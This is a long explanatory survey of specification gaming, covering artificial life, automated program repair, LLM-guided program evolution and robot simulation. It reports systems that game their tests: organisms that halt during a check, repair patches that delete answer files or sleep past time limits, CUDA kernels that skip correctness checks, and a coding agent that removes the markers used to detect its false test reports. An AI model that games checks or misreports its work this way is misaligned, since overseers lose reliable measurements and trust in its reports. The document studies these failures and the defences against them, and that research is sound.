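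Ray studied the ecology in detail only in runs that favoured short programs. In long runs that favoured neither short nor long programs, those of about 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, and then gave way, within one or two million steps, to programs of about 400 to 800 instructions. Tierra had no stated goal, but the experimenter's choice of one number still influenced what evolved.

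Another rule, a constant mutation rate, eventually killed two of the populations after their programs had grown about tenfold. At one error per 1,000 instructions, an 80-instruction program copies itself perfectly 92% of the time (0.999⁸⁰), but a 1,000-instruction program does so only 37% of the time. Both populations died out soon after their most common programs reached lengths of 700 to 1,400 instructions. In one of them, the last programs that could still reproduce had only sterile offspring.

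Ray also expected that setting the mutation rate to zero would let him study competition without evolution. But evolution continued if parasites were present, because they made inexact copies and moved pieces of code from one program to another. He had to add a rule requiring offspring to be identical to their parents.

The evidence for the main types in Tierra is good, because Ray saved the programs, could read their code, and could run any two of them together again. The evidence for his wider ecological claims is weaker. In one comparison, he started with hosts of 20 different lengths, and eight remained after 30 million steps. When he added a parasite, 16 types remained after 35 million steps, including the parasite. This suggests that parasites help preserve diversity, but he describes only one run of each kind.

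### Avida and its rewards

Christoph Adami, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, began work on Avida after he came across Tierra. He wanted a system in which researchers could run controlled experiments, as microbiologists do with bacteria. O'Neill reports that programming errors were a serious problem for about five years. The team would leave Avida running overnight and find in the morning that the programs had evolved in strange ways because of a bug.

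Avida's organisms also copy themselves and compete, but they can earn extra processor time by performing computations on numbers the system gives them. No score directly decides which organisms reproduce, but the experimenter chooses which computations to reward, so Avida falls between Tierra and an ordinary evolutionary algorithm.

One surprise came from the way the organisms copied themselves. Lehman and colleagues describe a study of sexual reproduction whose reviewers noticed that the populations fell into two groups, one with genomes about as long as the original 50 instructions and the other with genomes about twice as long. The researchers knew that duplication was possible in theory, but they did not know how it had happened.

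An Avida organism copies one instruction at a time in a loop and then checks whether it has copied the last one. In some organisms, a mutation added a second copy instruction to the loop, so the check came only after every two copies. Suppose such a genome has 51 instructions. The checks come after 50 and 52 copies and miss the end. The genome is circular, so copying continues from the beginning and reaches the end again after 102 copies. That number is even, so the check detects the end, and the offspring is twice as long as its parent.

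Another experiment, by Laura Grabowski and colleagues, rewarded digital organisms for following a trail of nutrients and penalised them for stepping off it. The organisms could sense nutrients and turns but not the end of the trail, so no one expected them to do better than overshoot by one step. In one run, an organism evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. Stopping after a fixed number of steps worked on that trail but would presumably fail on a longer or shorter one.

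### Organisms that stopped during a test

Charles Ofria, who helped create Avida as a student and later ran the Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State University, was studying how organisms cope with a high mutation rate. They can become more robust, so that mutations do less harm, or perform more of the rewarded tasks and so copy themselves faster. Lehman and colleagues report that Ofria wanted to study robustness alone, so he tried to block every mutation that sped up replication.

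Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused the run and measured how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment. It removed any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates should then have stopped rising. They stayed constant at first but later began to increase again.

Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, while the normal environment supplied random ones. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's numbers. Their measured replication speed was therefore zero, so the system kept them. In the normal environment, they performed the tasks and replicated quickly.

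The published account does not list the mutations involved, but two steps would be enough. In the first, a mutation makes an organism halt when it reads the test's numbers. The organism passes because it is no faster than its parent, and it loses little in the normal environment, where those numbers are rare. In the second, one of its descendants gains the ability to perform a rewarded task, but the system does not detect the gain because the descendant also halts in the test. Every later improvement in the lineage can pass the same way. This sequence would also explain why replication rates stayed constant until the first such lineage appeared.

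AI safety researchers have compared the case with deception by trained AI models, but the organisms' behaviour did not require intention. They were short programs with no information about Ofria's purpose. His test removed fast organisms that showed their speed during the test. Fast organisms that happened not to show it survived and passed that trait to their descendants.

### Why random inputs were not enough

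Ofria then gave the test the same random distribution of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates continued to rise. Organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time, using the random inputs as a source of randomness. An organism could, for example, perform a task only when an input number was odd.

A simplified model shows how this could benefit an organism. Suppose the organism performs a task with probability p, and performing it raises the replication rate by b. The system tests the organism once and removes it if it performs the task.

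- The chance of passing the test is 1 − p.
- The average gain in the normal environment is bp.
- The expected gain for a new mutant is therefore b × p(1 − p).

An organism that never performs the task always passes but gains nothing, and one that always performs it never passes. The best value lies between them, because

p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)²

The squared term is zero when p = 0.5 and positive otherwise, so the expected gain is greatest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25b. At p = 0.1 or p = 0.9, it is 0.09b.

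Repeating the test would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Suppose the system tests each mutant n times and removes any that performs the task even once. A mutant that performs the task with probability p then has an expected gain of b × p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is greatest when p = 1/(n + 1). With nine tests, the best organism performs the task a tenth of the time and has an expected gain of about 0.04b.

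The model leaves out what happens after a mutant passes the test. Ofria's system tested organisms only when a mutation occurred, so exact copies of a successful mutant faced no further test. A mutant with p = 0.9 passes only one time in ten, but if it does, its copies outgrow those of a mutant with p = 0.5. In a large population with many mutants, evolution might therefore favour values above one half. Lehman and colleagues also use one half, but as an example, and they give no measured probabilities.

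### The repair, and two versions of the story

Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent during the run itself, rather than in a separate test, and removing any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. This caught organisms that had replicated slowly in the test but quickly during competition.

This account appeared in 2018, many years after the experiment, and gives no replication rates, number of runs or evolved code. It is more credible because Ofria told much the same story about the fixed inputs in Discover (2005), where he described the organisms as playing dead. In that version, however, they stopped processing numbers during the test, and the article includes nothing about them ceasing to replicate, the random inputs or the repair.

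In the test, an organism that only stopped processing numbers would replicate at its ordinary speed, without the bonus, and one that halted completely would not replicate at all, but both would pass. The two versions could describe different organisms, or one could be a simplification.

O'Neill's article also offers some independent support for the method. In it, Richard Lenski, a Michigan State microbiologist who worked with Ofria, described Avida experiments that tested every mutation before it entered the population and allowed or blocked it according to its effect on fitness. Lenski did not mention organisms that behaved differently in the test, so the evidence that Ofria's group could run such an experiment is better than the evidence for exactly what evolved in it.

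### Evolution that switched off its own mutations

Researchers have also let the mutation rate evolve by making it part of the genotype, since a population needs mutations to improve and experimenters often have to guess how many. Lehman and colleagues, citing 2008 work by Jeff Clune and others, report that evolution turned mutations off entirely. This helped the organisms in the short run but greatly harmed their adaptation in the long run.

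The reason is that most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and the harm is immediate. Suppose half of an organism's offspring carry a fatal mutation, while a rival copies itself without errors. If both produce offspring at the same speed, the rival leaves twice as many survivors per generation, and after ten generations it has 1,024 times as many descendants. A useful mutation might have appeared in the first lineage after 100 generations, but the lineage will probably be extinct by then. Selection acts on present differences in reproduction, so it cannot preserve a mutation rate because of benefits that would come later.

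In an Avida experiment on the evolution of complex functions, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues rewarded organisms for logical operations, the hardest of which was determining whether two 32-bit numbers were equal. According to Discover, the shortest program Ofria could write for this had 19 lines, and the operation evolved in 23 of 50 runs. It never evolved when the researchers removed the rewards for simpler operations.

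Evolution took a surprising route. The team traced each successful organism back to the original ancestor and found that some of the mutations along the way had been harmful. In two cases, a mutation halved the organism's fitness but made possible a later mutation that completed the function.

Lehman and colleagues add that evolution does not switch off mutations unless the algorithm is forced to focus on short-term gains in fitness. An experimenter can also avoid the problem by fixing the mutation rate, but must then choose the rate.

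The effects of mutations can also preserve a trait that selection should remove. In Aevol, another system for digital evolution, organisms could secrete a substance that helped their neighbours but reduced their own fitness. Researchers first kept this penalty small, so that secretion evolved, and then increased it. Most populations quickly lost all their secretion genes, but some kept them, even when the researchers repeated the high-penalty stage many times from the same starting population.

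Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, examined the genomes and found that the surviving secretion genes often overlapped with genes essential to metabolism. Because the overlapping genes shared code, a mutation that stopped secretion would usually damage metabolism too. Frénoy thought this was probably an uninteresting artefact of the software until colleagues at a laboratory meeting told him that overlapping genes also occur in nature.

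## Evolving program code, from automated repair to language models

The programs in Tierra and Avida did no work outside their own virtual computers. Researchers have also evolved ordinary software, usually with a set of tests as the fitness function. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and checks what it does. GenProg, a 2009 bug-repair system, was one of the first to evolve large existing programs this way. Newer systems still score programs automatically, but a language model writes the changes.

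### How GenProg repairs a program

Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the method in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (2009). The user supplies a faulty C program, a test that fails because of the bug, and a few tests that the program already passes. GenProg searches for a variant that passes all of the tests.

Their worked example is a short program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If the first number is 0, the program prints the right answer but then runs forever. In the failing test, the inputs are 0 and 55, and the program should print 55 and stop. In a passing test, the inputs are 1071 and 1029, and the correct output is 21.

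GenProg first records which statements run during each test. It is most likely to change statements that run only in the failing test, and it rarely or never changes those that also run in a passing test. A mutation deletes a statement, inserts another one after it, or swaps it with another, each with probability one third. The other statement always comes from the same program, because a programmer who forgot a check in one place has often included it in another. In the example, copying the program's exit instruction into the part that handles 0 fixes the bug.

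Each generation had 40 variants, and a run lasted at most ten generations. About a third of the variants did not compile and scored zero. The score of the others was

fitness = 1 × (ordinary tests passed) + 10 × (bug tests passed)

With five ordinary tests and one bug test, the original program scores 5 and a complete repair scores 15. A variant that always prints its second number and stops passes the bug test, so it scores at least 10. A program's chance of being copied is proportional to its score, so this useless variant is at least twice as likely to be copied as the original. Only the ordinary tests keep it from being the final result, because GenProg does not stop until a variant passes every test.

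GenProg repaired ten programs totalling 63,000 lines, and a successful run took about three minutes on average. After unnecessary changes were removed, the average patch was four lines long.

The team also tested how the choice of tests affected the repairs. A web server called nullhttpd had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a server. When one of the tests sent a POST request, GenProg closed the hole and POST requests still worked. Without that test, the patched server answered every POST request with an error. Weimer and colleagues considered this a reasonable quick fix. Two other patches also removed functions that no test covered. A code formatter stopped handling one style of comment, and a Tetris game stopped loading its players' own settings.

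### Programs that passed without doing the work

Some later results were less useful. In the conference talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013) listed several under the heading of lessons learned.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only that the output was in sorted order, so the evolved program passed by always returning an empty list, which has no items out of order. A complete test would also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Weimer reports that more tests produced a better repair.

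In another experiment, the tests compared a program's output file with a file of correct answers. One candidate deleted the file of correct answers and output nothing, and the comparison counted this as a match. Lehman and colleagues add that many perfect scores then appeared at once, because the candidates shared a file system and the deletion affected every candidate tested afterwards, whether or not it had inherited the trick. An experimenter can prevent this by restoring the files before each test or by keeping them where candidates cannot write.

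This happened during work on compiled programs, which Schulte, Forrest and Weimer describe in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*. The 2009 study had already warned that a program for removing a temporary file could in theory evolve into one that deletes every file on the disk. It had recommended running candidates in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer.

In a third exploit, GenProg evaded a limit on processor time, meant to catch infinite loops, by producing programs that slept forever. A sleeping program uses no processor time, so it never reached the limit. A limit on elapsed time would have caught these programs.

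Weimer also reports that GenProg and the tests for the programming language PHP read different parts of the number that a program returns when it ends to indicate whether it succeeded. As a result, a program that always crashed counted as having passed.

Other candidates caused trouble without any obvious gain in score. Some shut down the command shell that had started them. Others used so much memory that the operating system killed GenProg itself. Some sent the developers so many emails that Amazon, whose computers the team was renting, suspected spam.

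Weimer was one of GenProg's developers, so these are first-hand accounts, but the slides give each only a line or two and no count of runs. He suggests checking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test. An empty program prints no errors, so it would pass a test that fails only when the output contains a certain error message.

### How many accepted patches only deleted code

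The GenProg team later ran a larger study, covering over 5 million lines of code and 10,000 tests. According to the project's website, squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*, GenProg repaired 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches behind that figure and those from two related systems, RSRepair, which makes random changes without evolution, and AE. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removed the defect.

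For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of GenProg's patches was plausible. Some of the tests had checked only whether the program returned the exit code for success, and ignored its output. GenProg had a correct patch for only two bugs.

| System | Bugs reported fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch | Plausible patches that only deleted functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
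| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |

The last column counts patches, and a bug could have several. Of GenProg's plausible patches, 95% had the same effect as deleting one line or block of code, or returning early from a function. Some of them introduced new security holes.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to see how far deletion alone could go. It found plausible patches for 27 of the bugs and correct ones for three, at least as many of each as the other systems found. This is strong evidence that GenProg's more elaborate search gave no advantage on these bugs.

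One reason is that a partial repair usually could not raise the score. Most of the bugs had only one failing test, and the original program already passed all the others, so a repair had to pass that test to score higher than the original. Qi and colleagues point out that a genetic search can then become little more than a random one.

They also reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly, with repaired scripts and additional tests that exposed the bad patches. GenProg then produced no patches. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) suggests why: the correct patches that two newer systems found for such bugs lay outside the range of changes GenProg could make. Better tests do help when the system can produce a good patch. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) summarises a separate study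 of GenProg and RSRepair, in which test suites that covered more of the code led to better patches.

The 95% figure is more informative than the stories because it has a known denominator. However, it applies to one collection of bugs and tests, and it counts deletions rather than mistakes, and some deletions are correct. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) describes a bug in a PHP function for comparing text, where Kali's patch had the same effect as the developers' fix, which removed a condition entirely.

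In a retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), GenProg's developers accept that tests are only a partial specification and that a program can always pass them without doing everything its users need. But they argue that deleting a rarely used function may be acceptable if it closes a severe security hole when no engineer is available. In one case study, they replayed past requests to a web server after a patch had disabled part of a function, and found no statistically significant change in the responses. This is a good defence of deletion as an emergency measure, but it does not justify the claim of 55 repaired bugs.

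### A language model as the source of mutations

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, evolves programs for mathematics and computing problems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes it as an evolutionary algorithm in which a language model generates changes to the programs. The model does not change during the search. Many researchers use OpenEvolve, an open-source system built on the same idea.

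Selection works as it did in GenProg, so a rare exploit can still take over. If the model proposes an average of one exploit per 1,000 programs, a run that tests 1,000 programs has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of producing at least one. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that if the exploit has an inflated score, the system may keep choosing it as a parent until its descendants fill the population, wasting the rest of the search.

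However, GenProg could only delete statements or reuse ones already in the program, whereas a language model can write a whole new component at once. Its training text also includes a great deal of test code and many discussions of how people cheat on tests. A language model may therefore produce in one step an exploit that would take GenProg a long series of lucky mutations.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of people who used AlphaEvolve, reports one user's account that the system had defined its own type of list and changed the meaning of "length". If a score depends on a list's length, such a program can return any value for that length. Randomly rearranging existing statements would almost never produce such a redefinition.

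A language model can also follow instructions and inspect code, which random mutation cannot. AlphaEvolve's developers listed common kinds of exploit in a prompt for a second model, which criticises the user's scoring function before a run begins. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, this caught common problems, but exploits still often appeared during the search. Vesper, the system described in *Effective Harness Engineering*, uses a separate model to read each candidate's code after scoring, and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents.

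### Faster graphics code that skipped the check

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, presented its AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. The system combined language models with evolution to speed up kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the original claim that the evolved kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the usual ones in PyTorch, a widely used software library.

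Sakana released the kernels with its report, so outsiders could examine them. A Twitter user found that some were bogus. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana admitted that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases, and that it could find other exploits. The company apologised, said it had closed many of the loopholes, and began revising its paper and results. The claim of a 10- to 100-fold gain would have no reliable support until someone measured the kernels again with a sound test.

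Sakana had used KernelBench, a set of kernel-writing tasks from Stanford. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, written by the benchmark's developers, lists common exploits. Some programs call an existing library instead of doing the work themselves, and others contain a new kernel but never use it. In another type, the kernel does nothing, and the test reads its output from memory that still holds a correct answer computed earlier. Such a kernel appears extremely fast because doing nothing takes almost no time. It resembles the sorting program that returned an empty list, except that here the test did compare the output with the right answer.

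### A coding agent that removed the markers used to check it

Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine in May 2025. It evolves a coding agent, a program that lets a language model edit files and run commands. The agent modifies its own code, and the system scores each new version on programming tasks and archives versions for later ones to build on.

The researchers noticed that the agent sometimes reported the results of tests it had never run. They tried to select against this with a function that detected false reports using markers that the agent's software wrote whenever it ran a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, which left the function unable to detect false reports, although it had been instructed to leave the markers alone.

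Ofria's digital organisms had also passed a test meant to remove them, but they could not change the test. Here the search could edit part of the checking system, which was protected only by a written instruction. GenProg's mutations could not have followed or disobeyed such an instruction. This is a single case, and it does not establish why the model made the change. As with the deleted answer file, the practical lesson is that candidates should not have access to the code that produces the score.

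### Weak verifiers in mathematics

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on dozens of mathematical problems and described the results in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* in November 2025. They often found that it exploited weaknesses in their verifiers, the programs that checked and scored its answers. One weakness was that a verifier checked only a finite number of points when a condition had to hold at every point. A function that must never be negative, for example, could dip below zero between the points checked.

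Another came from rounding. In one geometry problem, the mathematicians wanted an arrangement in which each point is the same distance from four others. Their first verifier accepted distances that were equal to within a tiny tolerance, and AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place. If five points are no farther apart than the tolerance, the distances between them can't differ by more than the tolerance, so the verifier accepts them as equal. Evolution had similarly put Punch's carbon atoms at a single point in space.

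Mathematicians can often avoid such problems by using exact arithmetic. This is easy in the 2026 work on Zarankiewicz numbers, which involves finding grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without a forbidden pattern. A computer can check each grid exactly. Most engineering problems do not allow such a complete check.

### Ambiguous limits and modest gains

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports two failures with OpenEvolve. The evolved program was meant to save memory while a language model processes a long text. The model stores information about each token (a word or piece of a word), and the program had to choose which tokens to keep within a fixed budget.

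In the first failure, the evaluator accepted the program's list of tokens without checking its length. A program could therefore exceed the budget, and the more tokens it kept, the less information the model lost. The researchers added a check that the length matched the budget, corrected the evolved programs and tested them again.

In the second, the search changed code that was supposed to be locked. The researchers had marked the part that could evolve, but OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers when it applied the model's edits. Its default prompt, an instruction to "suggest improvements to the program", did not mention them either. The researchers discarded the result and reported an earlier program from the same run. Since nobody had told the model which code was off limits, this looks more like a faulty set-up than disobedience.

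Evolution can also raise a score by fitting the scoring data too closely, even when the code has no loophole. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The search began with a simple probe and ended with one with a complicated internal structure. The evolved probes improved less on separate test data than their scores during the search suggested. The researchers also encountered unintentional reward hacking and found that building a reliable scoring environment took a lot of work.

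### Rates measured in 2026

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures the gap between the score a system optimises and the result its users want. Its experiments used three leading models and five types of agent, which repeatedly rewrote code to raise its score on public tasks. The researchers then scored the code on other tasks the agents could not see, and counted a case as reward hacking if the public score improved but the hidden one did not.

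By this definition, 73.8% of the optimisations on KernelBench were reward hacking, as were 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems. As the agents continued to optimise, the share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

These figures cover more than cheating in the ordinary sense. A kernel tuned to the data sizes in the public tasks may run no faster on others, and the study would count it along with a kernel that tampers with the clock. Qi and colleagues had a similar difficulty, since a deleted line may be an exploit, a crude fix or the correct repair. Both kinds of kernel are a problem for an engineer who wants faster code, but they need different remedies. More varied tasks would expose the over-tuned kernel, while tampering calls for protecting the clock.

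The study also tested having agents criticise their own work, either at random moments or when the score suddenly jumped. This reduced the rate on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. On ALE-Bench it had no consistent benefit and made the problem worse in some settings.

The figures were much lower in three public competitions to write fast kernels for AMD processors, where people used coding agents to help with their entries. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* reports that 4,889 of 141,800 entries (3.45%) were hacks. After the organisers introduced KernelGuard, which combines fixed rules, a check for physically impossible speeds and a language model that inspects the code, the rate fell to 152 of 40,998 (0.37%).

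Other differences between the periods before and after the change may explain part of the fall. The count also includes only entries identified as hacks, so it leaves out entries that contained no hack but worked only on the competition's own inputs. That is probably one reason the rate is so far below 73.8%.

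## Controlled comparisons of ways to prevent unwanted solutions

A controlled comparison varies one condition and holds the rest as steady as possible, unlike the before-and-after comparison for KernelGuard. Roboticists have used controlled comparisons to test several ways of preventing unwanted solutions. Most of this work concerns the reality gap between simulations and physical robots.

Researchers have measured the gap between simulation and reality in different ways. Jakobi (1997) reports in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* that some compared a controller's score in simulation with its score on the robot, while his own group had judged how similar the two behaviours looked. In that paper he instead counted a transfer as successful if the robot did the task, even if it moved differently. These measures can disagree. For example, a robot that scores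 0.9 in simulation and 0.7 in the laboratory has lost over a fifth of its score, but it may still succeed at its task of avoiding walls.

### Khepera controllers evolved with three levels of noise

In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that programs that worked on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. Some early attempts supported his warning. Stefano Nolfi and colleagues evolved controllers for the Khepera robot in simulation that performed badly on the real robot, although a few more generations of evolution on the robot itself fixed them.

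Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, suspected that the amount of random noise in the simulator mattered. They measured how a Khepera robot's sensors and motors responded, fitted equations to the readings, and built a simulator from the equations. In one task, the simulated robot had to drive fast and straight around a 50 cm square arena containing four cardboard cylinders. In the other, it had to reach a desk lamp from the far end of a larger arena.

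They ran each task five times at each of three noise levels: none, the level they had measured on the robot, and double that level. This made 30 runs of 1,000 evaluations each. They then loaded the evolved controllers onto a Khepera and gave each one a mark out of ten for the quality of its behaviour in simulation and another for how closely the robot reproduced that behaviour. The table shows the average marks.

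| Noise in the simulator | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match with robot | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match with robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Measured noise gave the best average in every column. Over both tasks, its ten controllers averaged 7.9 for their match with the robot, against 5.9 without noise and 6.1 with double noise. None of the ten scored below 6, whereas six of the other twenty did. A t-test on the individual marks gives p-values of about 0.01 and 0.02 for the two differences, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The weakness is that the marks are the researchers' own impressions, and the researchers do not mention hiding the noise level from whoever gave them.

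A controller can depend on the absence of noise. In one run without noise, the simulated robot turned exactly 90 degrees at each wall and circled the room indefinitely, which earned a good score. The real Khepera never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off this route. It then ran into things because its controller was blind on one side, which had not mattered on the simulated route.

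### Why double noise also failed

A controller that copes with a very noisy simulator does not necessarily work in the real world. One that approached the lamp almost perfectly in the double-noise simulator was useless on the robot, where it jittered from side to side, made very slow progress, and sometimes backed away into the rear wall.

This controller used one light sensor on each side, each driving the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp directly, the light reaching both sensors was just below the threshold needed to drive the wheels. In the simulator, noise often pushed both readings over the threshold at once, which drove the robot forwards. The real sensors were less noisy, so this seldom happened.

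Doubling the noise can have a large effect here. Suppose each reading lies one unit below its threshold and the real noise has a standard deviation of half a unit. If the noise is normally distributed, a reading crosses the threshold 2.3% of the time, and two independent readings cross it together 0.05% of the time. Doubling the noise raises these figures to 15.9% and 2.5%. At ten readings a second, the robot with doubled noise gets a push forwards about once every four seconds. The real robot gets one about once every three minutes, which is much longer than the 20-second trials.

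Too much noise also makes selection less reliable. Each evaluation consisted of two trials, and under double noise the same genotype could score very differently from one evaluation to the next. With no noise, a lucky or unlucky starting position could make a brittle strategy succeed brilliantly or fail completely. Jakobi and colleagues thought it was probably a coincidence that the measured noise level gave both the best behaviour in simulation and the closest match with the robot.

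The pattern of the noise matters as well as its amount. Simulators usually give each sensor independent noise, but Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that some groups of real sensors have correlated errors. She compared the usual model with one that added shared noise, and controllers evolved with the new model transferred better to real robots.

This could happen, for example, with a controller that averages its sensors. If eight sensors have independent noise, their average has about a third as much noise as one sensor (1/√8, or 0.35). If the noise rises and falls together in all eight, averaging removes none of it. A controller that looks steady in a simulator with independent noise may therefore be unsteady on a robot whose sensors share their noise, even if the simulator gives each sensor the right amount.

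### Making the unreliable parts of a simulator random

The failed lamp-seeker could rely on the extra noise because it was there in every trial. Jakobi concluded in 1997 that the experimenter should change the simulator between trials, not just add noise within them. He divided a simulation into two parts. The first, which he called the base set, is a small set of interactions with a basis in reality, such as how infrared sensors respond to a wall. The second is everything the programmer has to fill in arbitrarily to complete the simulated world.

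In Jakobi's method, the experimenter varies the arbitrary features so much from trial to trial that a controller can succeed consistently only by ignoring them. The experimenter also varies the base set, but only by about as much as the model might be wrong, so controllers have to tolerate the model's errors. Jakobi hypothesized that any controller that did well reliably under these conditions would work on the robot, even if the simulator was crude.

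He tested it first with a Khepera in a T-shaped maze. As the robot drove up the stem, a light shone on it from one side, and at the junction it had to turn towards that side. It therefore needed some memory of the light. The simulator took about 300 lines of code and modelled only a straight, endless corridor, not a T-shaped maze. After a certain distance, the program moved the simulated robot from the first corridor to the middle of a second one and turned it by 90 degrees.

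A robot at the junction of a real maze has an opening behind it, but the simulated maze had a continuous wall there. Jakobi made the sensors' response to this part of the wall unreliable. They returned the maximum value in some trials, a low value in some and random numbers in others. He also varied the corridor's length, its width (between 13 and 23 cm), the position of the light and the robot's starting angle. To allow for errors in the base set, he made the simulated robot veer slightly, by a different amount in each trial, and altered the range of its sensors.

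Good controllers evolved in about 1,000 generations. Each generation produced 100 offspring, and for each one the program tested the offspring and retested both parents in ten trials of 15 seconds. The total is

1,000 × 100 × 3 × 10 × 15 = 45 million seconds

which is about 17 months on a real robot. The simulation took four hours. Jakobi then tested one evolved network 60 times on a Khepera, in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide, and it turned the right way every time. The narrowest corridor was outside the range the simulator had used.

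### The triangle task again

For his second test, Jakobi used the Sussex gantry robot's task, which was to approach a white triangle and avoid a rectangle. The earlier controllers, evolved on the gantry itself, were about 80% reliable under suitable lighting but failed completely under a set of lamps that flashed at different rates, which the laboratory called the disco lights.

Jakobi's simulator did not model the lamps. It used only the fact that, on a brightness scale from 0 to 15, a point on a black wall nearly always read between 0 and 13 and a point on a white shape read 14 or 15. From trial to trial, the simulator changed how brightness varied within those ranges. Points on the floor or ceiling could return anything from 0 to 15, so a controller could not use them. Jakobi also randomised the image geometry and the robot's momentum to allow for the gantry's warped mirror, loose drive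 belts and sticking rails.

The evolved robot turned on the spot, sped up when the rectangle came into view, and drove towards the triangle when it appeared. Under the disco lights, it reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials. In three of the five failures, it started from the position farthest from the triangle and ran out of time. A fourth failure occurred while Jakobi was polishing the rails and blocking some of the light.

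The result does not isolate the effect of the simulator. Jakobi began with the earlier type of network and the earlier algorithm, but repeated runs produced no reliable controller. He then changed both. The final run used 6,000 generations, which would have taken over three years on the gantry, whereas the original experiment took about 36 hours. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the new network or the longer search. A fairer comparison would be to evolve the new type of network in two simulators, one with the random variation and one without.

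Randomisation also has to make a feature unhelpful often enough, because an exploit that fails only occasionally can still have the best average score. The same is true of circuits tested on several chips.

Jakobi thought the hardest part was identifying the arbitrary features, because many are side effects of how the programmer built the model. Sims did not know that his simulator gave energy to fast twitches, so he would have had no reason to randomise this. Too much variation also makes the search fail, because no controller does well reliably.

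### Scoring a controller on how well the simulator predicts it

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, describe a way to find a simulator's weak areas without knowing their causes. Their transferability approach uses occasional tests on the robot to learn which kinds of behaviour the simulator predicts well. It works as follows:

1. The algorithm evolves controllers in simulation.
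2. From time to time, it runs one on the robot and measures how far the real behaviour differs from the simulated one.
3. From these tests, it builds a statistical model that predicts the difference for controllers the robot has not tried.
4. It selects controllers on two objectives, their score in simulation and their predicted agreement with the robot.

The algorithm compares controllers on speed and predicted agreement separately, so one controller beats another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. Suppose walker A covers 30 cm per second in simulation with a predicted agreement of 0.2, B covers 20 with 0.9, and C covers 15 with 0.8. B beats C on both, so the algorithm can discard C. A is faster than B but has lower predicted agreement, so the algorithm keeps both, and the experimenter can pick B at the end. Agreement would be useless as the only objective, because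 a robot that stands still matches its simulation perfectly.

The method is based on the idea that the two objectives conflict, since the fastest controllers in simulation often get their speed by exploiting something the simulator models badly. In their main study, also from 2013, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux tested the approach on navigation with a small wheeled robot and walking with a four-legged robot. They compared it with a noise-based method inspired by Jakobi's and with methods that optimised on the robot. The transferability approach found controllers that were both good and transferable with about ten tests on the robot.

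Unlike randomisation, this method can steer the search away from a fault that nobody has diagnosed. If controllers that twitch quickly always perform worse on the robot than in simulation, the model learns to predict poor agreement for fast twitching. But the method does not correct the simulator, so it also steers the search away from behaviours that would work well in reality but that the simulator models badly.

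The statistical model can be wrong, and selection will favour controllers whose agreement it overestimates. Further tests on the robot can expose these errors, so testing needs to continue as the population changes.

### Rewarding new behaviour instead of progress

A fitness function can lead the search into a dead end even if the simulator is perfect. Lehman and Stanley proposed novelty search in 2008. In a longer study, *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), they point out that pursuing an objective can prevent the search from reaching it, a problem known as deception.

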